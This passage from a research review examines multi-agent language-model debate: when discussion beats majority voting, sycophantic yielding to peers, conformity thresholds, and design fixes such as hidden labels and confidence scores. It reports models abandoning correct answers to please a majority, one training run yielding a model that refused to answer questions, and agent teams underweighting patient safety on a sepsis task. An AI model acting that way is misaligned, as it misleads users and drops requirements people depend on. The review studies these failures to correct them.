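A changed answer may also be a reasonable response to evidence, a problem that *BASIL* (2025) raises for tests of sycophancy in general. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 80% sure of its own. Two peers, each right 70% of the time, give the other answer. If the peers' mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 4 to 1 to

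4 / (0.7/0.3)² = 0.73 to 1

which is a probability of 42%, so the model should switch. If the peers are copies that always answer alike, the second one adds no evidence. The odds are then 4 / (0.7/0.3) = 1.7 to 1, or 63%, and the model should keep its answer. The same transcript could therefore record a sensible decision in one group and a mistake in the other.

Rational deference differs from mere agreeableness in when a model yields. A rational model should yield more when it is unsure, as Guo and colleagues' models did. It should also yield more to better-informed peers, as five of Bito and colleagues' six models did when the prompt said that the others had seen the room. Whether the vote is public should make no difference, but it did for most of the same models. A single model can evidently show both rational deference and agreeableness.

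The effect of majority size is harder to interpret. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one measure of Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three and the remaining participants gave other answers. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often had no more influence than five. Giving ten participants no more weight than five seems irrational if they are independent, but is sensible if they are likely to be copies. Neither result therefore means much unless the model has information about whether the participants are independent.

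The most informative experiment would combine these tests with the comparison of training stages. Researchers would give the same questions to a model from before and after preference training, vary the accuracy of its peers, and tell it truthfully how accurate they are. If the training mainly adds agreeableness, the later version should yield more than the earlier one, even to peers who are only guessing. If the training mainly teaches the model to use evidence, the later version should yield more only to reliable peers.

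## Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Models can revise their answers for good reasons without improving the group's answer, because a vote already combines the information in their separate answers. Discussion helps only if it leads to a better group answer than a vote taken without it.

### What a vote gains

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote corrects some of their mistakes. With three models, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. With five models, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

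If the models all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%. For cases in between, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, estimate how many independent voters a group is worth. If ρ is the correlation between two models' answers, N models are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five models are worth 2.8 when ρ is 0.2 and 1.7 when ρ is 0.5. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is worth only two. The formula comes from an upper limit on the vote's error rate, so it shows roughly how much correlation costs rather than the vote's exact accuracy.

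Voting also amplifies errors. If each model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent models is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 31.7% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group will almost always choose correctly when each model is more likely to pick the right answer than any other. But with four options and a right answer 20 points more likely than the next, their general guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100.

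### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues then asked how reading one another's answers affects each model's chance of being right. They replaced the language models with a simple counting rule:

1. Each model has a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total.
2. The model answers at random, and its chance of giving an answer equals its belief in it.
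3. It reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.
4. It answers again using the new weights.

Let S be a model's total weight, p its belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. The right answer then has weight pS. If the models it reads also have an average belief of p, an average of np of their answers will be right. The expected new belief is

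(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

so on average nothing changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way: it rises and falls, but its expected value after the next bet is whatever the gambler has now.

Suppose three models answer the cyclist question. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer, 15 km/h, and 2 on the wrong one, 20 km/h, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Each then reads all three opening answers.

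| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Weighted average | | 60% | 64.2% |

The average belief is still 60%, but the vote is now right 64.2% of the time instead of 64.8%. The three models have all learned from the same opening answers, so an unlucky set misleads them all together. If they start with a 40% belief in the right answer, the same effect raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. Discussion can therefore change the vote's accuracy a little even when it leaves each model's expected belief unchanged.

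### Where the assumptions hold

The result requires a model's belief to match the average belief of the models it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. Copies arranged in a line or a ring may not, because they read different answers and their beliefs diverge. Choi and colleagues show that when different models all read one another, the pooled belief stays constant if every model has the same total weight.

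The argument doesn't require the models' errors to be independent. The expected number of right answers is the sum of each model's chance of being right, even if the models always make the same mistakes. Correlated errors reduce how much voting helps, but they don't stop each model's belief from being a martingale.

The result applies only when answers come from a fixed list. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that it doesn't cover creative writing, where there is no such list and a judge scores the quality of each text.

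The least realistic assumption is that models only count answers, so a sound proof has the same effect as a guess. It also means that models follow an answer only in proportion to the number of peers who gave it. If each of the three models instead adopted the majority's opening answer, each model's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8%, so its belief would not be a martingale, but the group's answer would be the same as in the opening vote. Hao and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o. Reading the others' reasons made individual copies more accurate but did not make their vote more accurate.

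### What the accuracy figures show

Choi and colleagues tested the theory by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of a model over five rounds. They describe the results as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and last rounds, but accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

These averages also begin after the first exchange, so they leave out the step from answering alone to answering with peers. Qwen got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right alone, but its copies averaged 54.0% after one round of debate. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 77.4%. The theory predicts no change at this step. The extra text may have confused a small model, as it seems to have done with Ministral-3-8B in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

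A more direct test gives the theory stronger support. The researchers ran the next round five times from the same point in the same debates. On formal logic, average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 points from one round to the next.

Average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. If models follow the majority, their accuracy might rise from 60% to 64.8% on half the questions and fall from 40% to 35.2% on the other half. The average would stay at 50%, but belief would not be a martingale on either half.

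On the five multiple-choice tasks, Qwen averaged 70.3% after two rounds of debate and 69.1% in a vote without discussion. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.7% with debate and 66.1% without it. These results are close to the tie that the theory suggests. On arithmetic, though, the accuracy of Qwen's vote fell from 99.0% without discussion to 76.0% after two rounds of debate.

The way researchers extract final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from Qwen's GSM8K solutions with the method Du and colleagues had used, debate beat the vote 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to write their final answers in a fixed format, the vote won 94.0% to 88.7%. Some early evidence for debate may therefore come from programs that missed correct answers. Other errors can make debate look worse. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that long transcripts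 had exceeded the amount of text the models could read, and that fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

### How good reasons could help

If models recognise good reasons, discussion should on average strengthen their belief in the right answer. Choi and colleagues simulated this by preventing a model from changing its answer once it was right. After five rounds, the models' vote was right on 68% of formal logic questions, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. The simulation requires the answer key and also preserves lucky guesses, so it shows only how much an ideal method might gain.

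Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a less artificial source of improvement. In their version of the counting rule, each model also adds weight according to its own critique of what it has read. Let m be the total weight that the critique adds. A critique that merely repeated the model's current belief would give pm of this to the right answer. The critique's advantage, δ, is how much more than that it gives to the right answer on average. The expected new belief is then

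p + δ / (S + m + n)

In the cyclist example, S is 5, p is 0.6 and n is 3. If the critique adds a weight of 2, and 1.6 of it goes to the right answer instead of 1.2, then δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points. If δ is negative, the expected belief drifts towards the wrong answer.

The gains shrink even if the critiques stay equally good. Total weight grows by 5 each round, so the next three rounds add 2.7, 2.0 and 1.6 points. Ten rounds add about 16 points, a quarter of them in the first round. The decline is partly due to the researchers' rule, under which models never discard old evidence, so a decisive proof counts for less in the fifth round than in the first. A real model might drop its answer as soon as it saw such a proof.

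Meanwhile, the models read more and more of the same text, so their answers become more alike. If the correlation between five models rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the group goes from being equivalent to 2.8 independent voters to 1.7. The vote can then become less accurate even as each model becomes more accurate. On three of the four mathematics tests that Liu, Chen and colleagues used, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't show which of the two effects caused the fall.

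#### Training models to use disagreement

The same researchers tried to increase δ through reinforcement learning. A model solves a mathematics problem eight times, and a program checks the answers. The model then reads two of its own solutions and answers again. In the more successful version, one solution gives the model's most common answer and the other gives its second most common, in random order. Training rewards correct answers at both stages.

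The table compares this with ordinary training on the same problems. The figures are average percentages over the four tests, for five copies of each model and one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
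| Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate added almost nothing to the vote after ordinary training, as the martingale result suggests. After debate training, it added 4.9 points for the largest model, but nearly all of that gain came from three competition tests with only 30 to 40 questions each. On the fourth test, which has 500 questions, debate added 0.2 points.

The comparison also favours debate because the debating copies write ten answers, while the vote counts only five. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a competition for strong school students, the debate-trained 8B model scored 33.3% in the five-answer vote, 37.9% after debate and 43.4% in a vote over 32 answers. A ten-answer vote would probably score between 33.3% and 43.4%, so it might do as well as debate. The training clearly made the models better at using one another's solutions, but it is still unknown whether this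 beats collecting more independent answers.

Other responses to the martingale result give some answers more weight than others. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by confidence creates an upward drift if confident models are more often right. Choosing more varied opening answers improves only the starting point. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), one model leads and the others criticise its answer, so the models no longer influence one another equally. This makes drift possible, but its direction depends on whether the leader can tell good criticism from bad.

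### Rewarding models that expect disagreement

*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which models are right from their predictions about one another. The method assumes that a model with the right answer to a trick question also recognizes why the others will get it wrong, while the others expect everyone to agree with them. In each round, every model privately reports its own beliefs and predicts the average beliefs of the rest. Models that predict more accurately gain more influence.

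Suppose four of five models assign 90% probability to a wrong answer, and the fifth assigns 90% to the right one. Each majority member predicts that the other four models assign the wrong answer 90% on average. The true average is 70%, because one of those four assigns it only 10%. The score is 1 minus the squared errors for both answers, so each majority member gets 1 − (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.92. The fifth model correctly predicts that the others average 90% on the wrong answer, so it scores 1.

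The protocol multiplies each model's influence by e^(η × score), where η sets how strongly scores matter, and squares the influences before the final decision. The fifth model therefore wins once it has more than twice the influence of each other model. If η is 1 and nobody's beliefs change, that takes nine rounds. A larger η reduces the number of rounds.

The weakness is that the score measures whether a model predicts disagreement, not whether its answer is right. A model with an unusual wrong answer may correctly predict that the others will reject it. It would then score 1 and gain influence over a majority that is right.

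The experiments barely test this danger. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used only questions that a single model consistently got wrong, then gave a minority of the models more critical personas and more random sampling. Almost any procedure that favours dissenters will help on such questions. The selection also affects their finding that ordinary debate beat voting by 22.1% to 14.0%, because any disturbance tends to help when the usual answer is wrong.

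With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, the method averaged 43.3% over six tests, against 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. (The paper's headline average of 49.9% doesn't match its six scores.) Weighting models by their confidence in their own answers gave 34.0%, so predicting the other models helped somewhat. But the results were unstable. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, accuracy on medical questions was 69.7% after two rounds, 27.1% after three and 42.3% after five. Under the theory, belief in the right answer should rise steadily, so its assumptions evidently failed there.

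### Drift towards the majority

Models can also drift towards the majority opinion. According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) showed that debates often converge on that opinion even when it is a common misconception. The counting rule already gives a majority more weight, but only in proportion to its size. Models that follow the majority more strongly than that will become more accurate on questions the group tends to get right and less accurate on the rest.

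*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, predicts that this effect has a threshold. A group moves to a shared bias when conformity passes a critical level. That level depends on the models' initial bias and on noise, such as randomness in their word choice. The paper borrows this idea from physics, where many small interactions can suddenly produce large-scale order.

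A textbook model from physics shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose a group chooses between two options. Let x be the difference between the shares that favour each, and let b measure the strength of conformity relative to noise. In the next round, the difference becomes tanh(bx), which is close to bx for small differences and never exceeds 1. If the group starts at 55% to 45%, x is 0.1. With b at 0.8, the difference shrinks to 0.08, then 0.06, and eventually disappears. With b at 1.5, it grows to 0.15, then 0.22, and the group ends up at about 93% to 7%. The threshold is at b = 1, where a small increase in conformity makes the initial lead last instead of disappearing, regardless of which option is right.

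In controlled experiments, the ICML researchers found a gradual change instead of a sudden jump. They expected this, because only a very large group can have a perfectly sharp threshold. Mixing different models made the change even more gradual. The researchers also found collective bias in investment decisions and in panels of models judging other models' work. These results are consistent with a threshold, but a gradual change in small groups is weaker evidence for one than a jump would be.

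### Why longer debates are wrong more often

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 7,300 runs with groups of three to seven models. Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. The longer debates accounted for 89.2% of all wrong answers.

This result is weaker evidence against discussion than it looks, because the models answered independently in the first round and most debates stopped as soon as everyone agreed. Most one-round debates therefore contained no discussion. They covered questions on which the models agreed from the start, and those questions are likely to be easier.

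Differences in difficulty alone could produce a large gap in accuracy between questions the models agree on at once and questions they discuss. Suppose three models answer questions that each have two possible answers. Each model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on the hard half, and their mistakes are independent. When all three agree at once, they are right 87% of the time. When they disagree, their initial majority answer is right 61% of the time. Discussion would therefore seem to lower accuracy by 26 points even if it never changed an answer. Pitre and colleagues also suggest that quick agreement often reflects easier questions, and they point out that most of the right answers came from longer debates.

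Comparing the opening majority with the final answer on the same questions is more informative. The percentages below are calculated from Pitre and colleagues' published transition rates.

| Questions | Opening majority right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8 | 47.7 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 41.3 | 61.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.3 | 66.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2 | 63.0 |
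| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 21.1 | 35.6 |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 70.5 | 61.5 |

The final answer was better than the initial one on five of the six datasets, although the 46.4% figure seems to show the opposite. These gains are hard to attribute to discussion because in some runs the models could look up evidence or use a calculator, and a moderator or supervisor could choose the final answer. Groups that started without a majority also seem to be counted as initially wrong, which would inflate the gains.

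The MedQA figure of 7.2% is especially suspicious because random guessing would score well above that on multiple-choice questions. Models often gave reasoning on MedQA without committing to an answer, so many opening answers may have been missing rather than wrong. Without a comparison group of models that reconsidered alone with the same tools, the table can't show how much the models learned from one another.

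On the ethics questions, discussion overturned a correct opening majority in 12.3% of debates and corrected a wrong one in only 3.3%. Moral judgements offer little to look up or calculate, so a minority with the right answer may have less evidence to show the others. Across the datasets, a correct minority lost in 11.4% of debates with three models and 17.7% with seven. Greater pressure to conform may explain only part of that increase, because a larger group is also more likely to contain a correct minority.

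### When different models have something to tell one another

The case for discussion is strongest when models make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to detect errors in other models' responses on tasks that involved writing mathematics problems, checking facts and deciding whether questions were answerable. If someone could settle every disagreement in favour of the model that was right, each pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. Pairs of models from different companies usually had the most to gain.

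That is an upper limit, and an ordinary vote between two models can't approach it because every disagreement is a tie. Discussion can do better only if it reveals which model is right. Debates that sought consensus beat both models only when the two were about equally good at finding errors. Otherwise, the result was close to the pair's average, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree with the weaker one.

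Debates in which models defended opposite answers before a judge did worse. On four of the six pairs, they scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone. Chen and colleagues got better results by asking debaters to supply missing evidence, acknowledge each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checked that their quotations were exact, and a judge then made the decision. This was the only format that beat the stronger model on average, and it also beat repeated answers from a single model that used the same number of tokens.

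These findings support discussion between different models that can show each other evidence. The martingale result for identical copies doesn't cover that case. Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that the collaborative format is at least as good as the others, but the proof compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcome of collaboration. It also assumes that collaborative debaters aim to inform the judge, and prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will.

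Their main score, F2, also gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. If half the responses contain errors, a checker that flags every response scores 83%. Some of the gain could therefore come from reporting errors more readily rather than from better judgement. Reporting errors more readily is still useful when a missed error would do serious harm.

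## Design changes that protect disagreement

Discussion improves on a vote only if some model keeps a better answer throughout and the other models recognise that it is better. In ordinary peer debate, a model may abandon a good answer. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, later renamed *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) describes three models that had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter", and none gave a reason. In the next round all three switched answers, so the majority moved from "pleasure" to "laughter".

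### Counting the cost

Three models that answer a question and then revise twice make nine model calls, so the fair comparison for their debate is a vote among nine independent answers rather than the three opening ones. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, a three-answer vote is right 64.8% of the time and a nine-answer vote 73.3%. A debate that is right 70% of the time therefore beats a vote among its opening answers but does worse than a vote among nine independent ones. Copies of one model share mistakes, so in practice the extra answers add less than this.

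Giving debate and independent answering the same number of calls still favours debate, because debating models also read earlier answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, nine independent answers total 4,500 tokens, as does a debate with three initial answers and six revisions. But a model also reads three answers for each revision, which adds 9,000 tokens, so the debate processes three times as much text. Its rounds must also run one after another, while independent answers can be generated at the same time. Few studies of new debate designs make this comparison.

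### Keeping the independent answers

The easiest protection is to have every model answer before it sees any other model's answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found this necessary when they generated conversations between pairs of models. If the second model saw the first model's answer, it generally adopted that answer, even when it would have answered differently alone.

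In most peer debates, the models already answer independently at first, but the system then discards those answers and counts only the last round. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) instead combines each model's answers from before and after the discussion, which requires no extra debate calls. A developer who keeps the opening answers can also find every case in which discussion reversed the opening vote and send those cases to a person.

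*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* chooses the opening answers for variety. A model writes ten candidate answers, and a program picks five with as many different conclusions as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one correct opening answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

However, choosing for variety discards information about how often each answer came up. Suppose six of the ten candidates give the cyclist's correct average speed, 15 km/h, and the other four each give a different wrong speed. A vote among the ten would pick the right answer, but a debate among the most varied five would start with one right answer and four wrong ones. This may be why the method did about 2 points worse than a plain five-answer vote on MMLU with both models, although it did better on most of the other tests.

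### Mixing model families

A model from another developer may not make the same mistakes as the other debaters. Zhang and colleagues tested mixing models by making one change to existing debate designs, which was to pick GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time a debater had to write. With Du and colleagues' protocol, the mixed debate averaged 76.7% over nine tests, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini filled every role and 69.9% when Llama did. The paper's headline gain of 6.4% is relative to the average of those two scores, and the gain over GPT-4o-mini alone is 2.4 points. In AgentVerse, a more elaborate design, the mixed version scored 74.0%, below the 75.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

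Mixing worked best when the two models were about equally good at the task. On five of the nine tests, the two models' single-model debates scored within 6 points of each other, and the mixed debate beat both on four of those five. On the remaining four tests, the gap was larger, and the mixed debate never beat the better model. In competition mathematics, for example, GPT-4o-mini's debates scored 75.4%, Llama's 57.3% and the mixed ones 71.1%.

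The mixed debate did no better than a vote among repeated answers from GPT-4o-mini with a similar number of calls. On the seven tests where a vote is possible, the debate averaged 80.0% and the vote averaged 80.4%. GPT-4o-mini was told to reason step by step for the vote, but the debaters were not, so a better prompt might put the debate ahead. But a vote among answers from both models might also do better, and comparing it with the debate would show whether the gain comes from mixing models or from the discussion.

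A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether adding it to a group will help. In a group of three choosing between two answers, the third vote matters only when the other two disagree. A model that is weaker overall can still be useful if it does well on those questions. If it only guesses on them, a third copy of the stronger model will probably be more useful.

A weak member can also make it harder for the group to recover from a mistake. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) followed models that began in a wrong majority on logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. All the models nearly always kept a right answer that the majority shared, so a weak model like Flash-Lite mostly adds a vote to the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong.

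### Hiding who said what

A debate prompt usually tells each model which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li, who derived the martingale result, suspected that these labels affect how much weight a model gives each answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) adds the labels to their counting rule. Suppose a model has a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 for each answer it reads, its chance of adopting the peer's answer is 3/7, or 43%. If it adds 3 for the answer labelled as its peer's and still adds 1 for its own, the chance rises to 5/9, or 56%, even though the peer has given no better reason.

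Their remedy is to remove the labels, which requires no training and no extra calls. In the main experiment, each model saw one peer, a copy of itself. When Qwen2.5 32B disagreed with its peer on medical questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across five models and four tests, the labels shifted models toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B, which gave its own answers extra weight.

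On the medical questions, hiding the labels also cut the rate at which Qwen2.5 32B gave up a right answer to a wrong peer by 64.3%, and the rate at which it accepted a correction by 14.9%. These are relative changes, so their effect depends on the starting rates. If the model had been losing 28 of every 100 right answers and correcting 67 of every 100 wrong ones, it would now lose 10 and correct 57, which saves 18 right answers but loses 10 corrections. If it had been losing only 10 and correcting 80, it would save about 6 right answers and lose about 12 corrections.

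Choi and colleagues mainly measured these switches, so their experiment does not establish that anonymous debate beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Anonymity also doesn't hide the size of a majority, because a model can still count the answers. Answers from copies of the same model deserve equal weight, but in a mixed group a more reliable model's answer deserves more, and without labels the others can't tell which answer that is.

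### Sharing confidence

Having each model report its confidence can also help when only one model has the right answer. As with confidence-weighted votes, this only works if the models that are right report higher confidence than the others. If every model reports 9 out of 10, the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates between ten models, which privately estimated their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%, but by the last round they averaged 83%. When models debated identical copies of themselves and were told that their chance was 50%, their estimates still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Winning a policy debate is different from being right about a fact, but the result suggests that hearing an opponent can make a model more confident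 when it should become less so.

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with its results on questions with known answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports one set of debates on MMLU between GPT-4o-mini and a Phi model in which accuracy was 83.5% with corrected scores and 80.1% with raw ones. The raw scores often failed to show which model knew more.

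*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* instead trains the models. Each model gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The training rewards correct answers, and it rewards high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong, so the models also learn when to rely on a confident peer. The figures below are average percentages over six tests, calculated from the published results.

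| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote among five answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied opening answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The combined method beat the vote by about 2 points, but it made 30 calls per question (ten candidates, then four rounds of revision by five copies), while the vote made five. The voting models also had no extra training. When the researchers trained models to pick the best answer but left out the reward for accurate confidence, debate with varied opening answers averaged 74.0% and 70.0%. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore seems to add 1 to 2 points beyond the gain from the rest of the training. It is unclear whether debate, with or without that reward, would beat a 30-answer vote by the trained models.

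### Scoring the whole exchange

Majority voting after the last round rewards whichever answer has gathered the most support by then. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, drop the goal of consensus. They tell the models that some participants may be adversaries and that they should change an answer only if it is clearly wrong. A program then scores every answer that came up at any point:

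1. An opening answer earns 20 points each time a model gives it.
2. When a model changes its answer, the old answer loses 25 points and the new one gains 30.
3. When a model keeps its answer, that answer gains 20.
4. The points from steps 2 and 3 count half in the first round of discussion, a third in the second, and so on.

Suppose four models answer the cyclist question, three with 15 km/h and one with 20. After one round, one of the three has switched to 20, so a final vote would be tied. The score is 60 − 12.5 + 20 = 67.5 for 15 and 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 for 20, so 15, the right answer, wins. If two of the three switch, 15 gets 45 points and 20 gets 60. Counting the opening answers therefore gives some protection, but a wrong answer still wins if enough models switch to it.

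The rule also gives more weight to a model that changes its answer than to one that keeps it. That makes sense if models usually switch for good reasons. But in Hao and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4o changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers, it went from wrong to right only slightly more often than from right to wrong.

Across eight tests with one round of discussion, ordinary debate averaged 54.1%. The warning about adversaries raised this to 55.7%, the scoring rule alone to 61.4%, and the two together to 64.4%, with almost no extra tokens. Most of the gain came from changing how the group decided. Some of it may come from breaking ties, since groups of three or four that combine a very weak model with a much stronger one often end without a majority. Cui and colleagues compared their method with other debates, not with a vote among the same number of independent answers,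 although they note that the opening vote can be better than the debate's result.

In a simulated attack that cut some models off from the others' messages, ordinary debate lost up to 20% of its accuracy. The scoring method's accuracy stayed steady and was sometimes slightly higher than without the attack, perhaps because the isolated models also didn't see their peers' wrong answers.

### When resistance goes too far

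Making models as stubborn as possible would be a poor fix for yielding too easily, because a model that never yields also rejects every correct objection. Zhang and colleagues compared five debate designs and found a related trade-off. The designs that corrected many wrong answers also overturned many right ones, while the cautious designs did little of either. In one design, a "devil" argues against an "angel" before a judge. With GPT-4o-mini, this design scored 51.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 71.7% for a single direct answer.

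Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to train models both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the program generated several replies and continued the conversation from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right and another for every right answer that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring replies and used equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting. For comparison, the researchers trained other versions only to resist or only to accept.

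They tested each version on conversations in which half the models started with a right answer and encountered a wrong one, while the other half started with a wrong answer and encountered a right one. The table shows their percentages as counts out of 200 conversations, and some totals differ by one because of rounding.

| Model and training | Right answers lost (of 100) | Wrong answers corrected (of 100) | Right at the end (of 200) |
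|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 75 | 66 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B, accept only | 79 | 63 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 35 | 22 | 87 |
| Mistral 7B, both | 47 | 59 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 45 | 62 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, accept only | 58 | 66 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 49 | 14 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, both | 20 | 69 | 149 |

A model that never changed its answer would end with 100 right answers. That would have improved the result for the untrained Mistral, which lost more right answers than it gained, but would have left the untrained Llama with 16 fewer. Training only to resist persuasion preserved 40 of Mistral's right answers but prevented 44 corrections. The same training did not protect Llama's right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Only the balanced training left both models clearly better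 off than never changing an answer would have.

The trained Llama also worked better with a weaker model. When two untrained models of 70 and 8 billion parameters debated trivia, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model spoke first, because it was then the first to read and react to its partner's answer. Balanced training removed most of this gap and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. The stronger model scored about the same alone, so the training mainly stopped the weaker partner from lowering the pair's accuracy.

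In an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter version, the probabilities that the trained model itself gave to the two answers predicted 96% of its decisions about whether to yield, and how confident the speakers sounded hardly mattered. This protects against bluster, but the model will still yield to a common misconception if it gives that misconception a high probability. The method also needs training questions with known answers.

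Later work trains models in debates more directly. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that saw their peers' responses during training reached a more accurate final vote in six of eight cases than models that did not. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama on competition mathematics, the vote's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trains models with a partner that learns to mislead them. As expected, their accuracy during training was slightly lower than with a cooperative partner. The self-debate training of Liu and colleagues has a similar aim, but it teaches a model to choose between its own conflicting solutions.

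A less demanding option is to change what the models must write. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) argues that a pool of conflicting answers can outweigh a sound derivation because no model has to find the error in any particular answer. In its method, each model examines a specific peer's reasoning and writes advice for that peer before any model revises. If all three members of a group advise each other, they write six extra messages per round, when they could instead generate six more independent answers. Specific advice can also be wrong, and in Hao and colleagues' tests, models yielded most often to plausible wrong arguments about the question.

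### Giving someone the duty to act

Protecting an objection achieves little if nobody has to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied this problem in teams that build something together instead of debating an answer. In one task, a manager and eight coders, all copies of one Claude model, wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the teams had to choose a balance. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

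Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, scored about 59 points lower than a single copy. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

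The obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility did not close it either.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. It raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points across the models, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. Adding a document where the manager set out the safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable on both tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

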